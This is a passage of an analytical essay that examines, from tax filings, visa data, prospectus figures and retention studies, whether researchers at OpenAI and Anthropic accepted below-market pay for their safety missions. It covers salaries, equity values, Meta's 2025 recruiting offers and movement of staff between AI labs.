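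The day after the launch, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000, or 57 percent, to $275,000, and asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers. Altman did this without waiting to see whether anyone would leave for DeepMind, so it is unclear whether anyone would have. But he and Musk evidently thought it too risky to rely on people's convictions alone to keep them.

### What rivals were offering

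In February 2016, Brockman sent Musk a memo on pay that listed what several researchers earned or could earn elsewhere. The table compares those figures, and one from Sutskever's later testimony, with what OpenAI paid or offered. It leaves out YC stock.

| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere, per year | Pay at OpenAI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | $6 million (Google) | $1.9 million in 2016, including a $1 million bonus | 68% less |
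| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million (Facebook, spoken offer) | $275,000 salary | 78% less |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 (Google, mostly stock) | $808,000 for part of 2016, including a $600,000 bonus | None in the first year |
| John Schulman | $250,000 (DeepMind), perhaps $300,000 after negotiation | $275,000 salary | From 10% more to 8% less |

Schulman, a co-founder, gave up little or no pay by joining, because the December raise had brought his salary up to what DeepMind would probably have paid. Zaremba, another co-founder, received the same raise, but it closed less than a tenth of the gap between OpenAI's salary and Facebook's offer. With three exceptions, including Sutskever, the founding team all had the same salary, so how much each member gave up depended mostly on what other employers would have offered.

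Counting the YC stock makes the discounts smaller. Brockman estimated that 0.12 percent was worth $125,000, after marking it down steeply because nobody could sell it for eight years. At that valuation, the founding team's 0.25 percent was worth about $260,000, nearly as much as the salary. Zaremba's package would then have been about $535,000, or 57 percent less than Facebook's offer, and Schulman would have been much better off than at DeepMind.

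Zaremba was finishing a doctorate at New York University when he joined OpenAI. He had interned at Google and Facebook, and Ward's *Alumni Q&A with Wojciech Zaremba, Co-Founder of OpenAI* reports that he turned down jobs at both, with salaries he called "borderline crazy". He also said the offers were two or three times his market value. If the $1.25 million was one of them, his market value was between about $420,000 and $625,000, and OpenAI's package, including stock, fell within that range. Declining Facebook's offer could still have cost him $700,000 a year, but that offer may have been exceptional and OpenAI's pay roughly normal for him.

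### Whether to use low pay as a test

Andrew Tulloch, an engineer earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, was close to accepting OpenAI's offer but worried about the pay cut. OpenAI was paying new recruits a $175,000 salary and a target bonus of $125,000, so Tulloch would have lost more than 60 percent of his income. In his memo, Brockman asked whether to use the cut as a screen by holding firm and telling Tulloch to come only if he was excited enough to accept it, since others had given up more.

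That would have been a much harder test of commitment than any interview question, because a candidate feigning commitment would have had to give up $500,000 a year to pass it. Musk rejected the idea, replying "Let's go higher" and adding that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or be "whipped by Deepmind". He preferred the most able researchers to the most committed ones, and was willing to revisit existing employees' pay if necessary.

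Small sums mattered to some candidates too. OpenAI and Facebook both paid interns $9,000 a month, but Facebook added free housing, and Brockman thought OpenAI might have lost an undecided candidate over the difference. But he did not think anyone good was accepting Apple's offers of $550,000 in cash. High pay apparently could not make up for a less attractive place to do research, so researchers who turned down more money to join OpenAI may have been drawn by the quality of the lab as well as its mission.

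### The 2016 tax filing

In 2016, its first full year, OpenAI spent $11.2 million, including $7.1 million on staff, according to tax filing data published by Siviq. It employed 52 people that year, and only 16 of them received more than $100,000, partly because many had joined during the year. Sutskever's pay accounted for more than a quarter of staff spending.

His $1.9 million consisted of a $900,000 salary and a $1 million bonus. Goodfellow, who had invented a well-known technique for generating fake images, received $808,243, though he only joined in March. Pieter Abbeel, a robotics professor who took leave from the University of California, Berkeley, and joined in June, received $425,000. Metz (2018) reported in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* that all three totals included signing bonuses. Scaling part-year pay up to twelve months would therefore exaggerate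 what Goodfellow and Abbeel normally earned.

Goodfellow's package looks designed to keep him from losing money by leaving Google. His $208,243 salary is about nine months' pay at the founding team's rate of $275,000, and his $600,000 bonus equals the stock he had been getting from Google each year. Goodfellow had told OpenAI that money was not his main concern, though he wanted to be able to buy a house in the San Francisco Bay Area. If the bonus was a one-off, his income would have fallen by nearly two-thirds in the second year, but he returned to Google after 11 months. He may have had other reasons for leaving, but his first-year pay provides no evidence that he accepted less money for the sake of OpenAI's mission.

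### Sutskever's $6 million

*Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Sutskever, testifying in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, said he had declined $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI. The $1.9 million he received in 2016 was $4.1 million, or 68 percent, less than that.

Leaving out the bonus raises Sutskever's discount from 68 percent to 85 percent, and including later years also raises it. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which collects the nonprofit's filings, lists his pay as $748,908 in 2017 and $175,000 in 2018. If Google would have paid him $6 million a year from 2016 through 2018, he gave up $15.2 million of a possible $18 million, or 84 percent.

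The $6 million figure was recalled in court a decade later, and Wang does not say how much of it was cash or stock, or how long the offer would have lasted. Earlier statements make it believable, however. Brockman's 2016 memo mentions "the numbers they threw at Ilya", and Sutskever told Metz in 2018 that he had turned down "multiple times the dollar amount" he accepted. That fits the figures, since $6 million is about three times $1.9 million.

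Google may also have offered Sutskever more than his research was worth to it. Altman believed that DeepMind's counteroffers were an attempt to kill OpenAI, and a company with that aim would pay extra to keep the new lab's research director. In that case, Google would have paid Sutskever less than $6 million if Altman had never tried to recruit him.

On OpenAI's side, the $1.9 million leaves out the non-cash attractions of the job. Sutskever became research director of a new lab and helped to decide its strategy. He also expected his pay to rise, as he told Metz. When the founders discussed creating a for-profit company in August 2017, Brockman said that Sutskever had in some ways contributed millions by giving up what he could have earned at Google. Brockman said this in talks about how to divide the shares, so he was treating the lost income partly as an investment that equity should repay.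 A month later, he and Sutskever told Musk and Altman that it had been a mistake to let the prospect of "financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions during the talks. Some of what looks like a mission discount in the early filings may therefore have been pay that Sutskever hoped to receive later.

### What the mission was, and who responded to it

These recruits accepted lower pay for a mission that was broader than safety. In its 2016 filing, OpenAI said it wanted to help build safe AI, spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible, and share its plans and capabilities openly. In its application for tax exemption, OpenAI promised to make its research freely available and said it had no plans to help develop commercial products, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. Metz described a recruiting message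 that combined openness with avoiding dangerous technology.

The founders knew that openness helped them hire. Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Like the biologists who took lower salaries in order to publish, OpenAI's recruits may have accepted lower pay partly for a career benefit, and nobody can separate that motive from the value they placed on safety.

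The best-documented recruits were also willing to work for other businesses. Sutskever and Goodfellow came from Google, Zaremba had interned at Google and Facebook, and Schulman had discussed pay with DeepMind. Abbeel is harder to classify because he came from a university and the documents mention no rival offer. But he soon left to start a robotics company, which suggests that OpenAI was not the only business he would work for.

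Sutskever and Brockman distrusted DeepMind. In 2017 they told Musk that they shared his concern that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, could create a dictatorship with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of what people can. A person with that fear might refuse to work there. But Sutskever worked for Google, DeepMind's owner, until OpenAI recruited him, and on launch day Musk still had to ask whether he was definitely coming. If OpenAI had never existed, Sutskever would most likely have stayed at Google and kept doing capabilities work. Accepting far less pay than he could have earned elsewhere made him much cheaper for OpenAI to hire, but it didn't bring anyone new into the field.

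### Shares for staff from 2019

Pay at OpenAI rose quickly after the first year. Schulman received $718,728 in 2017, more than twice as much as in 2016, and Zaremba received $508,584. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk, "We lose people on comp currently, but pretty much only on comp." He also wanted OpenAI to grow from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 300 by the end of 2019 and 900 a year after that. The mission had persuaded a dozen eminent researchers to accept lower pay, but it was unlikely to persuade 900 people, and it was already not enough to keep some employees.

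In 2018 Sutskever and Brockman each took $175,000, while five of their colleagues, including Dario Amodei, earned between $384,000 and $542,000. By then the founders had spent months discussing a company in which they might own shares, so their low salaries could reflect conviction, an expectation of equity, or both.

In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing power, in "attracting and retaining talented people", and in building AI supercomputers. The new structure would let it offer employees "startup-like equity", almost the phrase Altman had used to Musk four years earlier. Returns were capped, at 100 times the amount invested for the first investors, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Staff had to sign an agreement that OpenAI's duty to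 its charter came first, even if this cost them some or all of their stake.

Pay was only one reason for creating a for-profit company. According to OpenAI (2024), the founders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing, and that summer they and Musk agreed that a for-profit company was the next step. OpenAI would have needed investors to fund the computing even if its staff had worked for free. But OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) also lists attracting top talent as a reason. OpenAI had concluded that a mission and a cash salary were no longer enough to hire at the scale it wanted.

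Sutskever testified that his OpenAI stake was worth roughly $7 billion, which made him one of the company's largest individual shareholders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). That is about 460 times the $15.2 million he may have given up between 2016 and 2018. A person who cared only about money and did not mind risk would have made the same choice for a 1-in-460 chance of such an outcome.

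When Sutskever joined OpenAI in 2015, it was a nonprofit and had promised him no shares. He could not have counted on the stake that later made him wealthy, so his wealth does not prove that he joined for the money. Stakes like his make the tax filings useless as a guide to what OpenAI's staff earned after 2019. The filing for 2023 lists $300,000 in pay for Sutskever and puts no value on his stake.

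## Anthropic's pay and the value of its shares

Unlike OpenAI in its nonprofit years, Anthropic has always been able to offer equity, so whether it has paid below the market depends on what its shares were worth when it granted them. Public figures for 2025 and 2026 show no discount in salaries and are too rough to establish one in total pay. There are almost no figures to compare for 2021 and 2022.

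### The first two years

A pay discount is most likely in 2021 and 2022, when Anthropic had few research posts to fill. It also had limited cash. If it had employed 50 researchers whom richer rivals would have paid $1 million each, matching that pay in cash would have cost $50 million a year. The $124 million in funding it announced in 2021 would have run out in about two and a half years, even if it had spent nothing on computing. Anthropic probably paid lower cash salaries than Google could, and made up some or all of the difference in shares.

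Visa records contain too little data on Anthropic to test this. US employers that sponsor foreign professionals for H-1B visas must tell the Department of Labor what they will pay, so the filings are a rare public source on salaries at private companies. But Anthropic made only two filings in 2021 and two in 2022, according to *Anthropic, PBC — Visa Sponsorship*, a page compiled by the visa-services firm Ellis.

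Early recruits could provide better evidence by describing the offers they turned down, but even a truthful account of a pay cut can mislead. Suppose a researcher left OpenAI in 2021, where she earned $600,000 in cash and $300,000 in equity. Anthropic gave her a $300,000 salary and shares that investors would have valued at $500,000. She could truthfully say that her salary had halved, but her total pay fell by 11 percent, from $900,000 to $800,000.

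Anyone who left OpenAI before their equity vested also gave up a stake that later became far more valuable. The comparison should count both that stake and Anthropic's shares at their 2021 values.

Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had tried over the previous few years to give employees more autonomy, partly to compete with the inflated salaries and famous names of some big technology companies. This suggests Anthropic was losing some people to higher offers or feared it would. But researchers who accept lower pay for more autonomy are not necessarily accepting it for the sake of safety. An early pay discount is therefore plausible on general grounds, but pay data do not confirm it or show how large it was.

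### Salaries in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, Anthropic was sponsoring enough visas for a rough comparison of its salaries with OpenAI's. According to Nguyen (2025), *What top US tech firms pay their employees*, visa filings listed base salaries of up to $530,000 for technical staff at OpenAI and up to $690,000 for research engineers at Anthropic. Anthropic's top figure was 30 percent higher, whereas we would expect it to be lower if the company were using its mission to hold down salaries.

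But each of these figures may describe a single employee. Ellis' *Anthropic, PBC H1B Salaries* gives a median of $215,000 for 63 research engineer positions at Anthropic in 2025, less than a third of the maximum. For 223 "member of technical staff" positions, the median was $315,000 and the maximum $600,000. Job titles are too vague to properly compare these medians with OpenAI's for people with the same experience.

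The filings should at least be a fair guide to what colleagues in the same jobs earn, because an employer must pay a visa holder the prevailing local wage for the occupation or the wage it pays similar employees, whichever is higher. Anthropic therefore could not legally use a foreign researcher's enthusiasm for the mission to offer her a lower salary than similar colleagues.

The highest salaries rose sharply in the next round of filings. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic is quietly minting millionaires* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that two members of technical staff had base salaries of $1.12 million and $1.38 million. They could be leading researchers or experienced executives, since Anthropic uses the same title for both. The samples are also small enough that one or two unusual hires could change the comparison. In one quarter of fiscal 2026, the government certified 59 applications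 from Anthropic and 63 from OpenAI, according to Business Today (2026).

Job advertisements are a better guide to pay for ordinary jobs. Fore reported that in August 2026 Anthropic advertised base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade. The bottom of that range is close to the 2025 median for members of technical staff, so the million-dollar salaries were far from typical.

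Base salaries are an especially poor way to compare pay at Anthropic with pay at Google DeepMind or Meta. Alexandr Wang, one of Meta's most expensive recruits, allegedly had a lower base salary than either of those two Anthropic employees, but nearly all of his package was equity. Google was already paying Ian Goodfellow mostly in stock in 2016.

The salary evidence for 2025 and 2026 therefore doesn't support the claim that Anthropic pays less than OpenAI. Anthropic's total packages could still be smaller, because salaries exclude shares, which make up most of the pay at the top.

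### The rule against negotiation

A source familiar with Anthropic's hiring told Axios that the company has a standard process for setting pay and does not negotiate offers. In a system of fixed pay levels, a company bases each offer on how senior it judges the recruit to be. The offer stays the same whether the candidate has a better one from Meta or would work for half the salary.

This is close to the single pay scale under which a mission discount can disappear as a company grows. But the same rule can produce large discounts among the researchers whom rivals want most. Suppose two recruits are hired at the $2 million level. One has a rival offer of $1.8 million, so she gains $200,000 by joining. The other has a rival offer of $3 million and joins only because he values the mission at more than $1 million. Anthropic's payroll records show the same pay for both, though he has taken a one-third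 pay cut.

Elon Musk rejected using low pay to test the commitment of OpenAI's recruits. If Anthropic keeps to its rule, anyone with an unusually good rival offer faces that test.

How strict the rule is depends on how Anthropic assigns levels. It could achieve the same result as negotiating a sought-after researcher's pay by giving her a higher level. The salaries of more than $1 million also show that the pay scale covers a wide range. *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei earned a salary of $654,167 in 2025, less than half of the $1.38 million in the visa filing. His salary rose to $1.4 million in July 2026.

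According to Anthropic's prospectus, the company's seven co-founders all receive the same compensation, and each holds 2,185,400 stock options that he or she can exercise now. This suggests a preference for equal pay at the top of the company, though founders who control a business together have other reasons to divide it evenly.

### Average pay in the prospectus

*Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports, based on Anthropic's updated prospectus, that the company spent $1.7 billion on all employee compensation, including shares, in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $107,000 a month, or $1.28 million a year, for each of its roughly 5,300 employees.

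Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's stock-based compensation alone averaged $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees in 2025. OpenAI also paid salaries and one-time bonuses that in some cases reached several million dollars, according to CTech. Anthropic therefore appears to pay at least $220,000 less per person, and the gap is larger once OpenAI's salaries are included.

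This is the strongest sign of a discount in the recent figures, but it has several other possible explanations. The estimate for Anthropic divides three months of pay by the number of employees on the last day of the quarter. If the company was growing fast and had only 4,500 employees on average during those months, the annual figure rises from $1.28 million to $1.51 million.

Some of Anthropic's pay may also be missing from its reported costs because of accounting rules. Gerut reports that the Amodei siblings' restricted stock units (promises of shares delivered in instalments) would start to pay out only after Anthropic went public. Under US rules, if an award depends on a stock market listing, the company generally does not record its cost until the listing happens. If other employees' units came with the same condition, the third-quarter figure leaves out their cost.

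The two companies may also employ different kinds of people. Most of Anthropic's open roles in August were outside AI research and engineering, and a company that hires many salespeople will have lower average pay than one that hires mainly researchers, even if both pay researchers the same. The figures also come from different years. And because OpenAI has a mission too, even a real gap would show only how much more pay Anthropic's staff were giving up than OpenAI's.

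### What the shares were worth when staff accepted them

On 18 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 for its stock market listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) used the final prospectus to estimate the value of employees' equity at that price. Employees held options to buy 1.77 billion shares and restricted stock units for another 1.03 billion, together worth $232.5 billion, or about $43.9 million per employee.

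Few employees hold close to the average. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites estimates of up to 2,800 employees with more than $10 million and 600 early employees with more than $100 million. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, puts the number above $100 million at 400 or more. Part of the total also depends on future work, because employees had not yet worked long enough to receive the restricted stock units.

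More importantly, Anthropic did not offer people $43.9 million to join. An option gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, which US companies normally set at the share's estimated value on the day of the grant. For Anthropic's options, that price averaged $2.91. The shares covered by these options were therefore worth about $5.2 billion when Anthropic granted the options, and $147 billion at the listing price. Someone with options on 100,000 shares at $2.91 could make about $8 million at the listing price, though the shares were worth $291,000 when she received the options.

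A recruit compares offers by what they are worth at the time, so a mission discount has to be calculated from those values. Suppose that in late 2025, when Anthropic was valued at $183 billion, it granted a researcher $20 million of shares, while a rival offered her the same salary plus $25 million in cash for the same period of work. The table shows what her shares would be worth at different valuations if Anthropic issued no new ones.

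| Anthropic's valuation | Value of her shares | Compared with the rival's $25 million |
|---|---|---|
| $92 billion (if it had halved) | $10 million | $15 million less |
| $183 billion (late 2025) | $20 million | $5 million less |
| $965 billion (May 2026) | $105 million | $80 million more |
| $1.5 trillion (listing price, November 2026) | $164 million | $139 million more |

On the day she chose, she accepted $5 million less than the rival offered, a discount of 20 percent. She ended up far richer than she would have been at the rival, but a later rise or fall in the share price does not change the discount she accepted.

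Her gain would be smaller than the table shows, because Anthropic sold new shares as it grew. The funding round that valued the company at $965 billion, dated 28 May (Anthropic, 2026), raised $65 billion. It gave the new investors almost 7 percent of the company and shrank everyone else's stake by the same percentage. That round alone would reduce her $105 million to about $98 million.

Headline valuations can also differ because they count different shares. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) valued the company at $1.5 trillion at the listing price. Cameron valued it at $1.27 trillion after the first day of trading, even though the share price had risen to $97.17. Cameron's figure probably leaves out shares that employees had been promised but did not yet own.

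### What a recruit could have expected

In late 2025, nobody could be sure that Anthropic's valuation would rise fivefold within months. If investors had been sure, they would have paid nearly $965 billion straight away. Ignoring interest and any discount for risk, a price of $183 billion is consistent with a 19 percent chance of reaching $965 billion and an 81 percent chance of losing everything, or with many less extreme possibilities. Either way, the price already includes expected growth, so a recruit who counted that growth again would overvalue her offer.

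She might still have had good reasons to value the shares above or below the investors' price. If she had seen how quickly AI was improving, she might have been more optimistic than they were. But most of her wealth would have depended on one company. Investors in private companies also usually buy preferred shares, which pay out first if the business fails, so ordinary shares are worth somewhat less than the headline valuation implies.

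Even the founders' official pay shows how much the value of equity can change after it is granted. Gerut reports that the prospectus valued the stock and options the Amodeis received in 2025 at about $13 million. They would be worth about $330 million at a $2 trillion valuation, and about $250 million, or 19 times the original estimate, at the $1.5 trillion listing valuation.

The enormous wealth of Anthropic's early staff therefore does not show that they expected it when they joined. By contrast, someone who joined in the autumn of 2026, after Anthropic had raised money at a $965 billion valuation and filed to go public, could value her shares with much more confidence and expect to sell some of them soon.

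The rise in the share price also gives employees a financial reason to stay. If the researcher's $20 million grant was to vest equally over four years, she had agreed to work for $5 million of shares a year. By May 2026, each year's portion was worth about $26 million before dilution. A rival offering her $15 million a year would triple her original pay, but she could turn it down for the money alone because her shares were now worth more.

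The listing should make future discounts easier to measure. Shares now have a daily market price, and a researcher who expects Anthropic to prosper can work at Google DeepMind and buy Anthropic shares with her salary, rather than having to work at Anthropic to bet on it. Some uncertainty remains, because existing employees other than the founders could sell only 10 percent of their stock on the first day of trading, with another 35 percent becoming available after the company reports its 2026 earnings. The shares also fell 13 percent that day from their first trade, at $111.50, to the close.

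## Refused offers and movement between companies

In the summer of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg tried to recruit researchers from other frontier developers for a new superintelligence group at Meta, and offered some of them $100 million or more. Some Anthropic researchers turned him down. People who think a safety mission helps a developer keep its staff often cite those refusals, along with data on job moves in which Anthropic gains far more people from its rivals than it loses to them.

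### Meta's offers in 2025

Amodei said on the *Big Technology Podcast* that he had talked to plenty of employees who declined such offers, and that some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg" (Burleigh, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*). He did not raise anyone's pay in response, in keeping with Anthropic's rule against negotiation. He said that if Zuckerberg threw a dart and hit someone's name, that person should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. He thought Meta was trying to buy alignment with a mission, and that this could not be bought.

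Benjamin Mann, another of Anthropic's founders, gave a similar account on *Lenny's Podcast* that July. He said the best his colleagues could hope for at Meta was to make money, whereas at Anthropic they might affect the future of humanity.

Both founders have an interest in this explanation, and outsiders don't know how many offers Meta made at each company. Meta hired at least seven people from OpenAI that summer. It also hired at least two engineers from Anthropic, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. If OpenAI had three times as many suitable researchers as Anthropic, and Meta approached the same share of them at both companies, then staff at the two companies were about equally likely to accept. Altman also made almost the same boast as Amodei, saying that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's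 offers.

The sums may sound larger than they were. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) notes that stock options inflated many of Meta's figures. A package spread over several years is also worth less than the same amount paid at once.

An employee who would not even talk to Zuckerberg comes closer to being a refuser than one who heard the offer and declined it, because no sum could have changed the answer. But that employee was refusing Meta in particular and might still have taken a call from Google DeepMind.

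### Reasons to turn down $100 million

Amodei himself has credited employees' belief in Anthropic's equity, as well as its mission, for keeping them at the company. Anthropic was officially valued at $61.5 billion when Meta's offers arrived, and Shibu (2025) reported in *‘We Don’t Negotiate’* on 1 August that it was close to raising money at $170 billion. This timing made equity a strong reason to stay, because anyone who left that month would have forfeited unvested shares just before they nearly tripled in value.

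Ajay Agrawal, a professor of entrepreneurship at the University of Toronto, talked to some of the researchers whom companies were bidding for. He says in *What makes people say no to a $100 million job offer?* (MacLellan, 2025) that many were betting their equity in a younger company would become worth more than the offers. Others told him they cared more about the mission and believed their work could shape the future of civilisation.

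Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has suggested that employees also stayed because their shares were hard to sell. At many private companies, an employee who resigns has only a few months to buy the shares her options cover. If she can buy $10 million of shares for $1 million, she has to find the $1 million, and often tax on the $9 million gain, without being able to sell any of the shares. She can postpone that bill by staying, whatever she thinks of the mission. But shares she cannot sell are less attractive than Meta's, which trade every day, so the same problem could also have led people to leave.

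Anthropic's stock market listing should test whether hard-to-sell shares were keeping employees at the company. If they were, departures should rise in 2027 as employees become free to sell. The test will be imperfect, since even committed researchers may use the money to retire or start companies.

Staff whose shares had already risen sharply in value could have refused Meta's offers for financial reasons alone, whereas a recent recruit with $5 million in shares may have given up a fortune by refusing. Outsiders can't tell how many refusals were of each kind. MacLellan approached several people who had reportedly turned down huge packages, but none agreed to talk.

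Jennifer Chatman, who studies organisational culture at the University of California, Berkeley, told MacLellan that culture never makes up for weaker pay, but that competitive pay frees people to think about where they fit. That seems a reasonable reading of Anthropic in 2025. Its equity had become valuable enough that staff could choose an employer for its mission and be rich either way, so their choice showed a preference rather than a willingness to sacrifice wealth.

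### Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence

The most famous refusal of that summer came from Andrew Tulloch, the engineer whose worries about a pay cut had divided OpenAI's founders in 2016. He was then at Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that was led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati and did not recruit mainly on safety. Meta reportedly offered him $1.5 billion over at least six years, a figure it disputed. He declined, but joined Meta in October 2025.

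Tulloch's case shows why no refusal should be treated as final. In August 2025 he was among the AI researchers who had rejected an enormous offer from Meta, but by the end of the year he was working there. Amodei's remarks also date from around that August. Most of the Anthropic staff he had in mind may still be there, but the company's soaring share price has also given them a reason to stay.

Others soon left Thinking Machines too. In July 2026, Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, and Axios relayed a report that she was returning to OpenAI. Keenable's *The talent war runs one way*, a tally of publicly reported moves, lists six researchers who left Thinking Machines, four of them for OpenAI. About 20 OpenAI employees had followed Murati to the new company out of loyalty, but that loyalty did not keep the founding team together for long.

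Safe Superintelligence had a stronger safety mission than either company. Ilya Sutskever founded it in 2024 to build safe superintelligence and nothing else. At first it looked like a serious threat to OpenAI. To stop some staff from joining Sutskever, OpenAI reportedly offered them retention bonuses of more than $2 million and extra equity of $20 million or more (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). The mission may have drawn some of those people, while Sutskever's reputation or the prospect of equity in a new company may have drawn others.

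In 2025 Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive, Daniel Gross, to Meta. Gross was an investor and entrepreneur, so his departure is weak evidence about what researchers would do. But it shows that a company devoted entirely to safety can still lose its most senior manager to Meta, whose offers Anthropic's staff were refusing. At least one employee of Thinking Machines, which was not devoted entirely to safety, also turned Meta down. These cases are too few to rule out an effect of Anthropic's mission, but they make its staff's refusals much less distinctive.

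### Counting who stays

The best-known figures on retention come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that compiled them from public LinkedIn profiles. SignalFire (2025) calculated how many of the people each company had hired at least two years earlier were still there at the end of their second year. In August 2025, the firm's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* added a second measure, the number of engineers a company hires for each one who leaves. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* gives these ratios for the main companies.

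A newer set of ratios comes from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan (2026) published the firm's findings that August in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. In the table, the first two columns of figures are SignalFire's, and the last is Zeki's, for 2025 unless marked.

| Company | Still there after two years | Engineers hired per departure | Researchers and advanced engineers hired per departure |
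|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 2.07 | 3 |

Anthropic leads on every measure, but its lead over DeepMind on retention is only two percentage points. SignalFire's comparison covers people who had joined by about spring 2023, when Anthropic was small. If there were 150 of them, the gap amounts to three people. DeepMind kept its staff almost as well even though it belongs to Google, one of the companies that people who refuse offers would be avoiding.

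DeepMind's figure may be too favorable, however. The company reportedly holds some researchers to noncompete clauses, which bar them from joining rivals for six to twelve months while they stay on full salary. Someone waiting out that period may still list DeepMind as an employer on LinkedIn. People also update their profiles late for other reasons. When TechRepublic reported that Pobar and Bakhtin had left Anthropic for Meta, neither had changed his public profile.

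Meta's 64 percent is barely comparable with the rest. SignalFire could not separate Meta's AI researchers from its other employees, and Meta laid off about 21,000 people in 2022 and 2023, many of whom would have been recent hires. The measure does not distinguish these layoffs from resignations, including resignations on principle.

The remaining gap of 13 points between Anthropic and OpenAI is too large to be due to small numbers. The mission may explain why Anthropic's early recruits stayed, but they had also received the cheapest stock options and chosen a small company full of former colleagues and friends. Their retention is also weak evidence about the thousands of people Anthropic has hired since. Gergely (2026) still quoted the same percentages in June 2026, in *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2*, and SignalFire (2026) did not update them.

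SignalFire also reports that candidates accept 88 percent of Anthropic's job offers for technical roles. The figure comes from *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), which SignalFire prepared with one of Anthropic's heads of recruiting. Even if the figure is right, it covers only candidates who had sat through several interviews, including one about culture, and people who dislike a company tend to drop out before that point.

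### Moves between rivals

SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. SignalFire did not say whether it had adjusted for the companies' sizes, which makes a big difference to these ratios.

Suppose OpenAI has 2,000 engineers and Anthropic has 500, and each loses 2 percent of its engineers to the other in a year. Forty people move to Anthropic and ten move to OpenAI, a ratio of 4 to 1, although engineers at both companies are equally likely to switch. If 80 people moved to Anthropic instead of 40, the ratio would be 8 to 1, but an engineer at OpenAI would be only twice as likely to switch as one at Anthropic.

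A company's age and growth also distort the ratio. A company that is doubling in size has more jobs to fill with people from its rivals, and most of its own staff are recent hires still waiting for their first shares to vest. SignalFire expected some of the imbalance, calling Anthropic "the hot new startup" and DeepMind's long-serving team "ripe for movement".

Growth has an even larger effect on the number of people hired per departure. According to Zeki, research and engineering staff have grown by about 152 percent a year at Anthropic since 2022, 97 percent at OpenAI and 27 percent at DeepMind. If each company lost 10 of every 100 such employees in a year, DeepMind would have to hire 37 people for every 100 employees, and Anthropic 162, to keep growing at those rates. That is 3.7 hires per departure at DeepMind and 16.2 at Anthropic, even though the same share of staff left both companies.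 A higher ratio therefore doesn't necessarily mean that staff are more loyal.

Running the same arithmetic backwards gives an estimate of how many people leave. At a growth rate of 152 percent, Anthropic's ratio of 22 implies that it loses about seven people a year for every hundred it had at the start. OpenAI's ratio of 5.7 and its slower growth imply about 21. These are rough estimates, since the growth rates are averages over several years and the ratios are for 2025. But the difference is threefold, so Anthropic probably keeps its researchers better than OpenAI, even after allowing for growth.

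SignalFire's ratio for Anthropic is harder to believe. A company that doubles from 100 engineers to 200 in a year while hiring 2.68 for each departure has to hire about 160 and lose about 60, which is hard to reconcile with keeping 80 percent of its recruits for two years. With Zeki's ratio, it would lose only about five, which fits the retention figure much better. Zeki also leaves out managers, sales staff and interns, so its count is closer to the group that matters for frontier development.

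According to Zeki's data, 25 percent of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 joined Anthropic. Almost as many, 21 percent, joined Meta, which has a reputation for chaos and no safety mission, and 14 percent joined OpenAI. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of research and engineering hires fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26, and Anthropic and the French developer Mistral gained from the decline.

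### Why researchers moved in 2026

Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that the departures were due to cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to get shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Safety was not among the reasons they gave. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". DeepMind had also made it harder to publish, with a six-month embargo on some papers.

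A researcher with these complaints might join Anthropic, but she might just as readily join a new start-up. Jeff Dean had backed Anthropic in court against the Pentagon, but when he left Google in August 2026, he and three senior colleagues founded a company called Discovery Loop.

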